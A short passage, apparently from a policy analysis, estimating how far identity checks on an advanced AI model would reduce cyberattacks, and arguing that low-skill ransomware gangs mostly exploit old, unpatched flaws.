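The least skilled attackers can use a model that anyone can buy or download if they can't get Mythos Preview. This limits what identity checks can achieve, even though Anterola and colleagues assume that the checks work best against this group, cutting exposure to it to 0.1%. They estimate that keeping everybody out of Mythos Preview for six months while GPT-5.5 stayed on sale would have prevented about $6 billion of attacks on large firms but none of the low-skill crime, for which they assume both models are equally useful.

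Some ransomware gangs get in by tricking an employee, and others break in through a software flaw. Giving defenders a head start can hinder only the second kind, and only if defenders use it to fix flaws the gangs would have used. But these gangs mostly don't need new flaws. Sanabria (2026) had seen little evidence by September that criminals were routinely using AI to create zero-day exploits, and thought that flaws several years old were still "keeping attackers well fed" (*There’s now a Cyber Weapon Index*). A hospital that has left such a flaw open can stop those gangs by installing the old patch, whether or not Anthropic restricts its newest model.
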